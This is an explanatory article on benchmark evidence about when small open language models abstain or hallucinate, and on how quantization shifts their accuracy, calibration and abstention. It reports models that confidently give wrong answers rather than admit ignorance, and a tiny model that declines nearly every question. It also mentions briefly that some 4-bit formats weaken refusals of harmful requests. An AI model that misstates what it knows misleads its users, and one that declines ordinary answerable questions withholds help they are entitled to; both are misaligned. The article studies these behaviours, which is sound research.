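Listing "Unknown" as an answer option is a bad way to let a model admit uncertainty. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added it to true-or-false logic questions in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, and three commercial models chose it 34.5% of the time. Without that option, the models got about 66% of those questions right, where guessing would get 50%. Offering an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" instead of "Unknown" had nearly the same effect. On ordinary four-option questions,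 the extra option changed little.

Test questions may also have been in a model's training data. This can make rare facts look better known than they are, and a model could have learned which public questions to decline. Jackson and colleagues keep 90% of their questions private for this reason. Moon found that 86 of the 1,000 main test questions overlapped with the models' published post-training data. Leaving them out did not change the main conclusions, but Moon did not check the much larger text used in earlier training. Such checks are possible only when developers release the data, which rules out most open-weight models. At least a quarter of the rare facts should therefore be the tester's own, from a field the tester knows well. If the model does much better on the public questions, and they are not obviously easier, its results on them should be given little weight.

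### What counts as a pass

For a user who wants answers only when they are at least 75% likely to be right, a reasonable pass under the permission prompt would be:

- **Reliable answers.** Accuracy when answering stays above 75% even at the low end of its margin. With 60 answers, that takes about 52 right. Model B has 48, so it needs a longer test before it can pass.
- **Well-chosen abstentions.** In the forced run, accuracy is clearly lower on the questions the model had declined than on those it had answered. This should also hold among the rare facts alone, or the model may simply be declining whatever looks obscure.
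- **Little needless caution.** The model declines no more than one in ten of the twins, and no more than one in ten of the common facts that it gets right when forced.
- **Problems spotted.** It points out the missing answer or false premise in at least 40 of 50 questions in each group.
- **Stable results.** It meets the other four conditions under both wordings of the permission.

The cut-offs are matters of judgement, and someone asking about drug doses should set a higher t. A model that also passes under the plain prompt is safer to give to other people, who won't know to add the extra line. A model that passes only with the extra line can still be useful if its owner puts that line in the system prompt and then repeats the test.

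## How often small open models admit they do not know

On hard factual questions, most small models rarely admit that they don't know. When Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B don't answer correctly, about four times in five they give a wrong answer rather than admit ignorance, although the prompt tells them that admitting it is better. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate is more than nine in ten. A few very small models decline to answer most questions, but they also know very little.

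### The AA-Omniscience questions

These figures come from AA-Omniscience, an Artificial Analysis test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science. Jackson and colleagues used an automated agent running on GPT-5 to write the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources. They then tried each question on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard enough.

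One question is about the energy content of coal coke, to one decimal place (24.8 million Btu per short ton). Another is about which type of error JavaScript gives when someone uses the "delete" operator on "super.prop". The agent discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed, because it tested knowledge of a source rather than a subject.

The models answer without a search tool or documents. The prompt's instructions are to give just the answer, and to make it clear if they don't know or need more context.

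Most of the questions require specialist knowledge, so a model that fails here may still do well on everyday facts. The test also can't show whether a model that declines these questions would decline easy ones. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the questions' style could suit OpenAI's models because GPT-5 wrote them, though any such advantage did little for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

### Results for small and large models

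The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Qwen3.5-27B gets 21% right and has an index of −42, so it gets 21 + 42 = 63% wrong. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 79% of questions it doesn't get right, which is 63 ÷ 79, or 80%.

The table applies this arithmetic to scores published in 2026. The accuracy figures for Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-397B, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5 come from the March version of the leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues maintain, and both scores for Claude Fable 5.1 come from the September version. The index scores come mainly from Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) and its September post about the small model MiniCPM5-2B (Artificial Analysis, 2026). That post also gives the accuracy of MiniCPM5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B. Doubleword, a company that hosts open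 models, republishes the accuracy of Gemma 4 31B. All the models had reasoning on except MiniCPM5-1B.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 63% | 80% | −42 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20% | 65% | 81% | −45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16% | 69% | 82% | −53 |
| gpt-oss-20b (high reasoning) | 16% | 79% | 93% | −63 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 20% | 22% | −12 |
| MiniCPM5-1B | 1% at most | about 1% | 1% | −1 |
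| *Larger models* | | | | |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 31% | 61% | 89% | −30 |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 39% | 49% | 80% | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | +43 |

Differences of one or two percentage points mean little. Qwen3.5-9B's measured accuracy was 15% in March and 16% in September, although the model had not changed. Qwen3.5-27B's results are a reasonable first guess for Qwen3.8-27B, which has the same number of parameters, but newer training could easily have changed how readily it declines to answer.

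In the table, nearly all of the gap between GPT-5 and the smaller Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B is in factual knowledge, though Artificial Analysis describes both as also trailing GPT-5 on avoiding hallucination. GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B guess equally often when they don't have the right answer, but GPT-5 scores better on the index because it answers correctly almost twice as often.

Even Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest closed models, guesses on nearly three quarters of the questions it can't get right. But there are far fewer such questions, so the person asking gets 24 wrong answers per hundred questions instead of 63.

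Some closed models now know a lot and usually admit what they don't know, which no small model in the table does. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched a new version of the test without the questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the table. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with an index of 54 and has a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and only 5% incorrectly. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a hallucination rate of 4%.

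People who run a local model can get a comparable score themselves, because Jackson and colleagues released a tenth of the original questions. Developers could have trained on these, but so far that doesn't seem to have distorted the scores. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only 0.2 points between the index on public questions and on private ones. The public set is too small to support conclusions about a single subject, and a model's ranking can vary by subject. In the original results, the closed model Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

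### How knowledge grows with size

The Qwen3.5 family is useful for studying the effect of model size because one developer released similar models in a wide range of sizes. These accuracy figures, measured with reasoning on, come from Jackson and colleagues' March leaderboard.

| Qwen3.5 model | Active parameters | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | all | 12.8% |
| 9B | all | 14.7% |
| 27B | all | 21.0% |
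| 35B-A3B | 3B | 20.5% |
| 122B-A10B | 10B | 24.7% |
| 397B-A17B | 17B | 31.4% |

Across the full range of sizes, each doubling adds about 3 percentage points. The borderline 35B-A3B model uses only 3 billion parameters for each token, yet it has about as much factual knowledge as the dense 27B model and far more than the dense 4B one. This supports the view that the number of facts a model stores depends on its total parameters, not its active ones. It also gives someone with plenty of system memory and a small graphics card another reason to choose a mixture-of-experts model.

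Accuracy depends on more than size. Gemma 3 27B, from March 2025, got 12% right. Qwen3.5-27B, which is the same size and about a year newer, got 16% without reasoning and 21% with it. With 6,000 questions, the margin of error is about one point, so the gain from reasoning is unlikely to be chance. Reasoning may help a model recall a fact by letting it write out related ones first. It may also make the model more willing to answer, which would raise accuracy without improving recall.

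The prompt lets the models decline to answer, so all these accuracy figures depend partly on how often they do. Qwen3.5-0.8B got only 1.1% right, while the similar-sized Llama 3.2 1B got 6.9% and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B got 5.5%. Qwen3.5-0.8B is the newest of the three and seems unlikely to know that much less. It may have declined more often, or failed to finish its reasoning.

Larger models don't consistently admit ignorance more often. In the Qwen3.5 family, the hallucination rate is 82% at 9 billion parameters, 80% at 27 billion and 89% at 397 billion. Among the Gemma 4 models, the smaller ones are clearly more cautious. Artificial Analysis gives index scores of −24 for E2B and −20 for E4B, against −48 for the 26B A4B model and −45 for the 31B. If E4B knew as much as the 31B model, its score would imply a hallucination rate of 50%, compared with 81% for the 31B. E4B surely knows less,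 so its rate would be even lower.

Jackson and colleagues also found that, across open-weight models generally, accuracy rose with parameter count but larger models did not consistently hallucinate less. Size alone did not predict the index, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 had a better index than some larger models. Artificial Analysis later described low scores on the test as "a known correlation with smaller model size". That is right for the knowledge half of the index, but the hallucination half probably depends on post-training, since models from the same family can differ so much.

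### MiniCPM5-1B and its 1% hallucination rate

By September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, had the lowest hallucination rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, at 1%. G9v3-3B, apparently another very small model, was second at 12%. A Hugging Face user asked OpenBMB why its model was beating the leading closed models and whether it might be close to an ideal tool for retrieving knowledge.

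Its accuracy rules that out. In May, Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) gave its index as −1. If about 1% of its replies were wrong, and wrong replies exceeded right ones by about one percentage point, it got at most 1% right after allowing for rounding, or 60 of the 6,000 questions. It declined nearly all the others.

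A program that always replied "I don't know" would beat MiniCPM5-1B on both the index and the hallucination rate, although Artificial Analysis calls declining "the more honest posture". A reply to the user, apparently from OpenBMB, says that a small model can get a good hallucination rate by often declining hard questions, so readers should also look at accuracy and the share of questions answered. It gives this as the reason the developers had not advertised the result.

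Declining to answer is still clearly better than what other models of this size do. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters typically score between −70 and −89. Qwen3.5-0.8B without reasoning scored −89, which means it answered at least 89% of the questions wrongly. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate may suit systems with a search tool, where admitting ignorance can trigger a search. Whether MiniCPM5-1B would work well in such a system depends on how it handles easy questions. If it declines those too, it will search even for simple facts such as the capital of Australia.

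The newer MiniCPM5-2B has 2.6 billion parameters. According to Artificial Analysis, it attempts 29% of the questions and answers 8% of all questions correctly, so about 28% of its attempts are correct. If it chose which questions to attempt at random, it should also be able to answer about 28% of the ones it declined, which would imply more knowledge than Qwen3.5-27B, a model ten times its size. That is very unlikely, so whether it attempts a question probably depends partly on whether it can answer it correctly. Its choices are still not good enough to rely on, since more than two thirds of its attempts are wrong.

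### SimpleQA and the gpt-oss models

In OpenAI's August 2025 model card, *gpt oss*, gpt-oss-20b got 6.7% of SimpleQA's short factual questions right and 91.4% wrong, so it left only about 2% unanswered. The larger gpt-oss-120b got 16.8% right and 78.2% wrong, leaving about 5% unanswered.

OpenAI's 91.4% hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions. Artificial Analysis divides by the number of questions the model didn't get right, which would give 98% here. The two rates are close because the model answered so few questions correctly. For a model that got half the questions right and half wrong, OpenAI's rate would be 50% and Artificial Analysis's would be 100%, so readers comparing model cards need to check which definition each developer used.

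These results are now mainly of historical interest, but newer results for the same models are no better. On AA-Omniscience, gpt-oss-20b has the worst index of the small models in the table. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna (max) vs. gpt-oss-120b (high)* gives the larger gpt-oss-120b an index of −49. That is better, but it still means far more wrong answers than right ones.

The same model card reports a much higher abstention rate on PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people. On that set, gpt-oss-20b got 15.5% right and 53.2% wrong, and left about 31% unanswered, roughly fifteen times the share it left unanswered on SimpleQA. OpenAI may have trained its models to be more careful about facts about individuals, or the model may recognize unfamiliar names more reliably than unfamiliar facts. Either way, a single abstention rate for gpt-oss-20b would be misleading, because the rate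 varies so much between the two question sets.

### Questions that have no answer

All of these tests ask about facts that somebody knows. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, combines 20 datasets and concentrates on questions a model shouldn't answer outright. These questions may have no known answer, rest on a false premise, leave out necessary information, ask for a subjective opinion or depend on facts that may have changed since training.

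The researchers made some of the incomplete questions by removing information from mathematics and science problems. For example, a problem might ask how many apples Anna has left after giving away three, without saying how many she had. A good reply asks for the missing number. The datasets also contain ordinary questions, so the benchmark can detect a model that declines to answer anything.

The researchers tested 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to closed models such as GPT-4o, and used a small grading model to classify whether each reply abstained. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. AA-Omniscience shows the same pattern, but it makes more sense here because a model doesn't need stored facts to detect that a number is missing.

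In the best-known finding, training models to reason reduced their abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training usually covers. One comparison was between a small model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and s1, a reasoning model built from it. Abstention probably fell because nearly all the training problems have answers and training rewards the model for reaching one, so it gets almost no practice at recognizing when a problem can't be solved.

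Results from 2026 suggest that reasoning does not always have this effect. MiniCPM5-2B, a reasoning model, declines about 70% of the questions on AA-Omniscience. Gemma 4 E4B scored −20, also with reasoning on. GPT-5 fits the older finding a little better. Its index was −10 at both low and medium reasoning, but its accuracy was slightly higher at medium, which implies that its hallucination rate rose from about 76% to 80%. These results do not directly contradict AbstentionBench, because recognizing an unknown fact is a different task from spotting a flawed question, and reasoning could help with one while hurting the other.

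Newer tests of how small models handle flawed questions are hard to compare. Apple's on-device model went along with false premises 69% of the time in Pandey and colleagues' test, while Minerva did so 23% of the time in a different test. But Minerva's prompts invited a correction, and the pattern matching used to grade Apple's model could have missed some corrections, so the true gap is probably smaller.

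## Whether abstention follows what the model knows

A model may decline questions because it would get them wrong or because the prompt mentions declining, and the share it declines doesn't show which. Moon ran the most direct test of this on small open models, and most of them responded more to the prompt than to whether they would be wrong. But small models do have a usable signal of whether an answer is right, and other research shows that internal confidence influences the decision to abstain.

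### Changing the threshold and changing the wording

Moon tested twelve models: three training stages each of OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The last stage of each is the released version. Half of the 1,000 short factual questions came from PopQA and half from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. When the models had to answer every question, they got between 35% and 61% right, so abstaining could prevent many wrong answers but could also lose many right ones.

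The prompt stated the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. For a threshold of 0.75, it read "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and gave abstention three quarters of the credit for a right answer. To follow this rule, a model has to treat abstention as an option, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold.

At this threshold, all twelve models scored below zero, the score a program would get by always abstaining. The final OLMo 3 7B scored highest, at −0.23. It declined to answer about 700 questions, and its score implies that it got about 165 of the others right and 133 wrong. Each wrong answer loses 3 points, so the wrong answers subtracted more than twice as many points as the right ones added.

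Moon then added one line to the prompt for 500 of the questions: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." Average abstention rose from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more often, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. When the prompt stated no scoring rule, adding the line still raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

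| Model | Rule alone, t = 0.5 | Rule alone, t = 0.9 | With "I abstain" line, t = 0.5 | With "I abstain" line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5% | 5% | 95% | 94% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12% | 8% | 92% | 94% |
| Average of all twelve | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| *Other models* | | | | |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 29% | 50% | 50% |
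| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 37% | 97% | 98% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 66% | 79% | 80% |

Abstention can't rise much from 93%, so the flat result with the added line is weak evidence by itself. But the models' abstention rates could have risen much further without the line, as could those of Mistral 7B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 with it. In these cases, no model abstained much more often at the higher threshold.

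### Which questions the models declined

What a model knows affects which questions it answers. With the "I abstain" line, the twelve models answered only 7% to 9% of the questions on average. When forced to answer everything, they were right on about 85% of the questions they had chosen to answer, compared with 47% overall.

The declined questions tell a different story. If a model would get a share A of all questions right, answers a share c of them, and would get a share B of those right, then its accuracy on the rest would be:

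(A − c × B) ÷ (1 − c)

With A = 0.47, c = 0.09 and B = 0.85, this comes to about 43%, so the models could answer the questions they abstained on almost as often as they could answer questions in general.

The rule alone separated the questions somewhat better for OLMo 3 7B. Moon's scores imply that, when forced to answer, the model was right on about half of the questions it had answered under the rule and a little over a quarter of those it had declined. But on 200 harder questions from SimpleQA Verified, it declined 88% and got all 24 of its answers wrong. Without the rule, it had answered about 12 of the 200 correctly. These numbers are small, but they show that a model can decline most questions and still be bad at choosing which ones to answer.

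### Contradictory decisions

If a model estimates that an answer has a 60% chance of being right, it should give that answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.75 and above. Whatever its estimate, it should never decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one. Checking for this inconsistency doesn't require knowing the model's estimates.

Moon applied the test at five thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.99. Under the rule alone, the share of questions with contradictory decisions averaged 13.5% and ranged from 1.4% to 40.1%, with the final OLMo 3 7B the highest. The low figures for some other models are weak evidence of consistency, because those models almost always answered, which left few chances for contradictory decisions.

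A contradiction doesn't prove that the model ignored its own estimate. Mentioning a higher threshold might change the estimate itself, and some decisions could be nearly random. In a separate run with random sampling, Moon asked OLMo 3 7B each of 100 questions five times with the same prompt. It made the same decision all five times on only 45 questions. The other three final models were consistent on 67 to 82.

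### Decisions when the model is given the probability

The models might follow the rule if they were told how likely their answers were to be correct. Moon tested this on 50 questions by showing each model its own earlier answer and a stated probability, from 20% to 95%, that the answer was correct. The model then had to either give that answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, for example, it should give the answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9.

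The measure compares how much a higher threshold reduces answering in cases where the rule calls for a change and in cases where it doesn't. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The twelve models averaged 0.037. The measure heavily penalizes gradual switching, so a model that switched at the right places but not sharply could score only 0.22. But the switching points were also wrong. When the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the probability at which OLMo 3 7B became more likely to answer than abstain rose only from 0.55 to 0.68, and for Tulu 3 it fell.

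These models can make the comparison to some extent. When the prompt described a quiz without giving a real question or answer, Tulu 3 scored 0.48, compared with 0.05 when its own answer was shown. One reason is that Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the stated probability but still responded weakly to the threshold.

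Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, though on only 20 questions each. But this ability hardly carried over to ordinary questions. With the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased Qwen3-14B's abstention by 3.4 points and Phi-4's by 2.6.

### The model that beat always abstaining

OLMo 2 32B was the only model with a clearly positive score under the rule alone, at +0.33 with a threshold of 0.75. It answered 64% of the questions, and its score implies that about 88% of those answers were right. OLMo 3.1 32B scored −0.07, which is too close to zero to distinguish from always abstaining.

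A user who wants answers that are at least 75% likely to be right would do well with OLMo 2 32B and this prompt. This doesn't show that the model follows thresholds, because it declined slightly fewer questions at 0.9 than at 0.5. Its level of caution may just happen to suit 0.75. The result also depended on the prompt's wording. Adding the "I abstain" line raised the model's abstention at this threshold from 36% to 98% and removed nearly all of its advantage.

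### Limits of the study

The twelve models are not independent tests. OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, for example, share nearly the same post-training. Moon varied the threshold only in Kalai and colleagues' wording, with and without the added line, and used only short factual questions. The added line also both names abstention as a possible reply and restricts the form of the reply. The restriction alone probably doesn't explain the line's effect, since asking for a reply of a few words lowered abstention.

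None of the models belongs to the newest families, such as Gemma 4 or Qwen3.8, and reasoning models were tested only briefly. OLMo 3 Think, which reasons before answering, abstained on 35 of 100 questions at a threshold of 0.75 and 38 at 0.9, a difference that could be chance. The 32-billion-parameter models ran at 8 bits per weight, and the same compression slightly lowered OLMo 3 7B's score. The evidence that wording matters far more than the stated number is strong for the models tested, but it is uncertain how far this applies to current models.

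### Questions that invite "Unknown"

How often a model abstains depends on the type of question as well as the instructions. The three commercial models chose Ling and colleagues' added "Unknown" option on 34.5% of true-or-false questions, but on at most 7.4% of questions in each of four tests that gave four options per question.

Difficulty doesn't explain this gap. On LogiQA, a four-option test of logic problems, the models got only 51% to 73% right, yet they seldom chose "Unknown". The labels don't explain it either, because relabeling the true-or-false options as A, B and C changed little.

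Without the "Unknown" option, the models got 66% of the declined questions right, but some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. If a model can work out a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with even odds, it gets k + (1 − k)/2 right. By this estimate, a score of 66% means the models could work out the answers to about 32% of the questions they declined.

The true-or-false questions are logic puzzles, so "unknown" can also mean that the premises don't determine whether a statement is true. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, their explanations cited the puzzle rather than their own ability at least 94.6% of the time. Many of these replies may therefore be wrong answers about the puzzle rather than admissions of ignorance.

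The models did choose "Unknown" far more often when the premises left the answer open (85.1% of the time). But how often an "Unknown" reply is correct depends on how common such puzzles are. If half the puzzles have no answer, about 71% of "Unknown" replies are correct. If only one in ten has no answer, that falls to about 22%.

In the E2B and E4B sizes of Gemma 4, the post-trained versions chose "Unknown" noticeably more often than the base versions. The gap had largely closed in the 26B A4B and 31B models. On logic puzzles at least, an "Unknown" answer therefore deserves more suspicion from a model running on an 8 GB card than from one running on a 24 GB card.

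### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

The main opposing evidence comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Kumaran and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three open-weight models. Of those three, only Gemma 3 27B is small; the other two have 80 billion and 671 billion parameters.

Researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and made each model choose an answer, to measure its confidence before it could abstain. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. In all four models, lower confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second. For Gemma, each rise of 10 percentage points in confidence cut the odds of abstaining by about 43%.

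To test whether the link was causal as well as predictive, the researchers changed Gemma's internal state directly. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly favored its answer over abstaining and 25 on which it favored its answer only slightly. They used the average difference between the two groups in the numbers inside the model as a "confidence" direction. Pushing Gemma along this direction while it processed 500 other questions lowered abstention from about 28% to 7.0%, and pushing it the opposite way raised abstention to 66.5%.

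This is good evidence that something inside Gemma controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it is confidence. The researchers chose the two groups by comparing the answer with the abstention option, so the direction may partly represent readiness to abstain. The first experiment avoids this problem because it measured confidence before offering that option.

Whatever the signal is, it says little about whether Gemma is right. When Gemma declined two thirds of the questions, 59.2% of its remaining answers were correct. When it declined only 7%, 53.7% were. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.63 on these questions and 0.53 when Gemma stated its confidence in words. (The paper also reports 0.81 in connection with a separate set of questions used for calibration.)

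Confidence also leaves most of Gemma's decisions about whether to abstain unexplained. Confidence and question difficulty together scored 0.084 on a measure of fit where 0 means no help in predicting abstention and 1 means perfect prediction. Confidence can still have a real, even causal, effect on abstention while accounting for only a small part of it.

### How both findings can hold

Kumaran and colleagues mostly kept the prompt fixed and compared questions, while Moon kept the questions fixed and changed the prompt. Both sets of results fit a model that answers when an internal signal is above some cut-off. The signal affects which questions the model declines, and the wording of the prompt largely sets the cut-off. The threshold stated in the prompt often has little effect on the cut-off.

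Qwen3-14B had a good confidence signal but used it poorly when deciding whether to answer. Its P(True) had an AUROC of 0.88, yet under the rule at 0.75 it answered 83% of the questions and got only about 60% of those right. Moon got a positive score from the same signal by applying the threshold outside the model.

A model's stated confidence can also conflict with its decision whether to answer. On about 65% of the questions, OLMo 3 7B declined to answer under the 75% rule even though it stated a confidence above 75% when asked separately. Moon also tested whether the models' decisions reflected their knowledge less well than P(True) did, but the results varied too much between models and methods of analysis to tell.

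A stated threshold can work in a small model, as Kumaran and colleagues found with Gemma. With their first prompt, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. They then tried 20 rewordings and kept one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. With this prompt, abstention rose strongly with the threshold, though Gemma was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 54%. So Moon's finding doesn't hold for all small models, but anyone who relies on a stated threshold needs to find a wording that works and check it on their model.

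### What a user can infer from the reply

Under an ordinary prompt, the fact that a model answers is almost no evidence that it knows the answer. Moon's twelve models abstained on only 4% of questions when the prompt didn't mention abstaining, so their answers can't have been much more accurate than the 47% they achieved when forced to answer everything. An answer was better evidence with the "I abstain" line, when between 81% and 84% of answers were right, but the models then answered fewer than one question in ten.

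An "I don't know" is some reason to doubt that a model knows the answer, but the model may still know it. In the four-option test, Gemma got 55% of the questions right when it had to choose. Assuming its answers would have stayed the same, it would have correctly answered 43% to 50% of the questions it later declined, by knowing or guessing. The range reflects a small inconsistency in the published figures. The comparable figure for GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA was only about 9%, so its abstentions were a much better sign that it didn't know the answer.

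When a small model declines a question that has an answer, it is often worth asking for its best guess and checking that against a reliable source. If the model answers when asked the same question again, that does not confirm the answer. OLMo 3 7B switched between answering and declining on more than half of the questions Moon repeated, with nothing new in the prompt.

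## What compression does to accuracy, confidence and refusals

Most people who run a local model use a quantized copy with about 4 or 5 bits per weight, but most published scores come from the 16-bit original. (gpt-oss-20b is an exception because it was released at about 4 bits.) A 4-bit copy of a model with 7 billion or more parameters usually loses between zero and four percentage points of accuracy. Very small models and copies below 4 bits lose more. Some 4-bit formats also make a model refuse harmful requests far less often, even when its answers seem as good as before.

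### Accuracy

As well as measuring speed, Knoop and Holtmann compared the accuracy of 16-bit and 4-bit copies on three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, GSM8K has multi-step school maths problems, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a passage.

| Model and format | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 16 bits | 77.3% | 89.0% | 74.9% |
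| Qwen3-8B, NVFP4 | 75.1% | 87.1% | 72.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B, 16 bits | 62.0% | 82.5% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, AWQ | 59.0% | 82.0% | 39.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, NVFP4 | 58.0% | 78.9% | 38.0% |

AWQ also uses 4 bits but loses less accuracy, probably because, unlike NVFP4, it rounds only the weights. NVFP4 is faster, but for a single user the extra speed does little to make up for the lost accuracy.

Losses grow quickly below 4 bits, because removing each bit roughly doubles the typical rounding error. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) compared 13 llama.cpp formats on Llama 3.1 8B. In a format name such as Q3_K_S, the number is the approximate bits per weight, and the last letter stands for small, medium or large.

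| Format | File size | GSM8K | MMLU | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 16.1 GB | 77.6% | 63.5% | 69.5% |
| Q3_K_L | 4.3 GB | 74.1% | 62.3% | 68.8% |
| Q3_K_M | 4.0 GB | 73.2% | 62.0% | 68.1% |
| Q3_K_S | 3.7 GB | 68.3% | 59.3% | 65.5% |

The smallest 3-bit file lost nine points on the maths problems but less than one on HellaSwag. An error in any step can spoil a long calculation, so tests of short answers may miss this damage. The largest 3-bit file is only about 0.7 GB larger and recovers over half of the loss in maths, so files with the same nominal bit width can differ considerably in accuracy.

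Compression usually reduces accuracy more in small models than in large ones. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) tested models on questions that invite stereotyped answers. With weights stored at 4 bits, Gemma 3 1B lost 4.5 points of accuracy and Gemma 3 12B lost 0.3. But Qwen3 4B lost 0.6 points and Qwen3 8B lost 2.2. Storing the weights as 8-bit whole numbers changed accuracy by less than a point in all ten models.

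There is little evidence about models compressed to around 2 bits per parameter. Bonsai 2 27B, from the company PrismML, is a version of Qwen3.8-27B in which every weight is −1, 0 or +1. Its 7.2 GB file averages about 2.1 bits per parameter and fits on a 12 GB card. PrismML says Bonsai keeps 98.2% of the full model's benchmark score. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, had Bonsai and a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B assign three labels to each of 47 messages. The 4-bit copy got all three labels right on 19 messages, and Bonsai did so on 12.

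Nearly all of the gap came from the label for whether a message refers to something said earlier. The 4-bit copy got 28 of these right and Bonsai got 18, and 23 of Bonsai's 29 errors were the same mistake. This was a small test with reasoning off, while PrismML's figure is an average over 14 benchmarks with reasoning on. Both results could be accurate, because a model can lose a single ability without its average falling much.

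### Confidence and the decision to answer

Compression can change a model's confidence without changing its answers. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) measured calibration in five models of up to 7 billion parameters, compressed to 4 and 8 bits. The changes were mostly small, with no consistent direction. Calibration tended to improve in Mistral 7B and to stay the same or get worse in two Qwen2.5 models.

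There were exceptions. At 4 bits, Llama 2 7B's average confidence fell by 13% on a test of recognizing toxic comments, but its accuracy fell by 14%, so lower confidence was appropriate.

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, tested eight models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on nine sets of questions. Calibration error was higher after 4-bit compression in 58% to 67% of the 72 pairs of model and question set, depending on the compression method. If compression made no difference, it would be higher in about half of them, so this is a modest tendency.

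The same study found larger changes in whether a model treats a question as answerable. Each question came with a passage that might not contain the answer, and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "answerable" and "unanswerable". They made most of the 4-bit copies with GPTQ, a method that runs sample text through the model to decide how to round its weights. With Wikipedia text as the sample, the copies agreed with the originals on 74% of questions. Agreement rose to 85% when three quarters of the sample consisted of questions on which the original was nearly undecided.

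Compression most easily reverses borderline decisions. If a model gives 51% to "answerable" and 49% to "unanswerable", a slight change in its scores can reverse the decision, whereas a split of 95% to 5% would withstand much more rounding. A compressed copy can therefore decline different questions from the original while scoring about the same overall. The published abstention rate for a 16-bit model is a weak guide to how the compressed copy on a user's card will behave.

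Whether compression makes a model more or less cautious also depends on the wording of the prompt. Paxton and colleagues tested five wordings and counted how often models chose "Unknown" when the passage did give the answer. Compression moved this rate in the same direction under all five wordings in only 13 of 50 combinations of model and format.

*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a more dramatic effect, that compression changes the subjects in which a model is good at judging its own answers. Llama 3 8B answered the same 3,000 quiz questions at 5-bit and 16-bit precision. The main measure, the M-ratio, divides how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by a measure of performance on the questions.

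| Subject | M-ratio, 16 bits | M-ratio, 5 bits | AUROC, 16 bits | AUROC, 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 1.54 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Science | 1.44 | 1.35 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Geography | 0.80 | 1.21 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| History | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Arts falls from the best subject to the worst in the M-ratio ranking. The AUROC, which directly measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, gives the same order of subjects at both precisions. Cacioli concludes that the reordering comes from the division in the M-ratio, not from the confidence signal.

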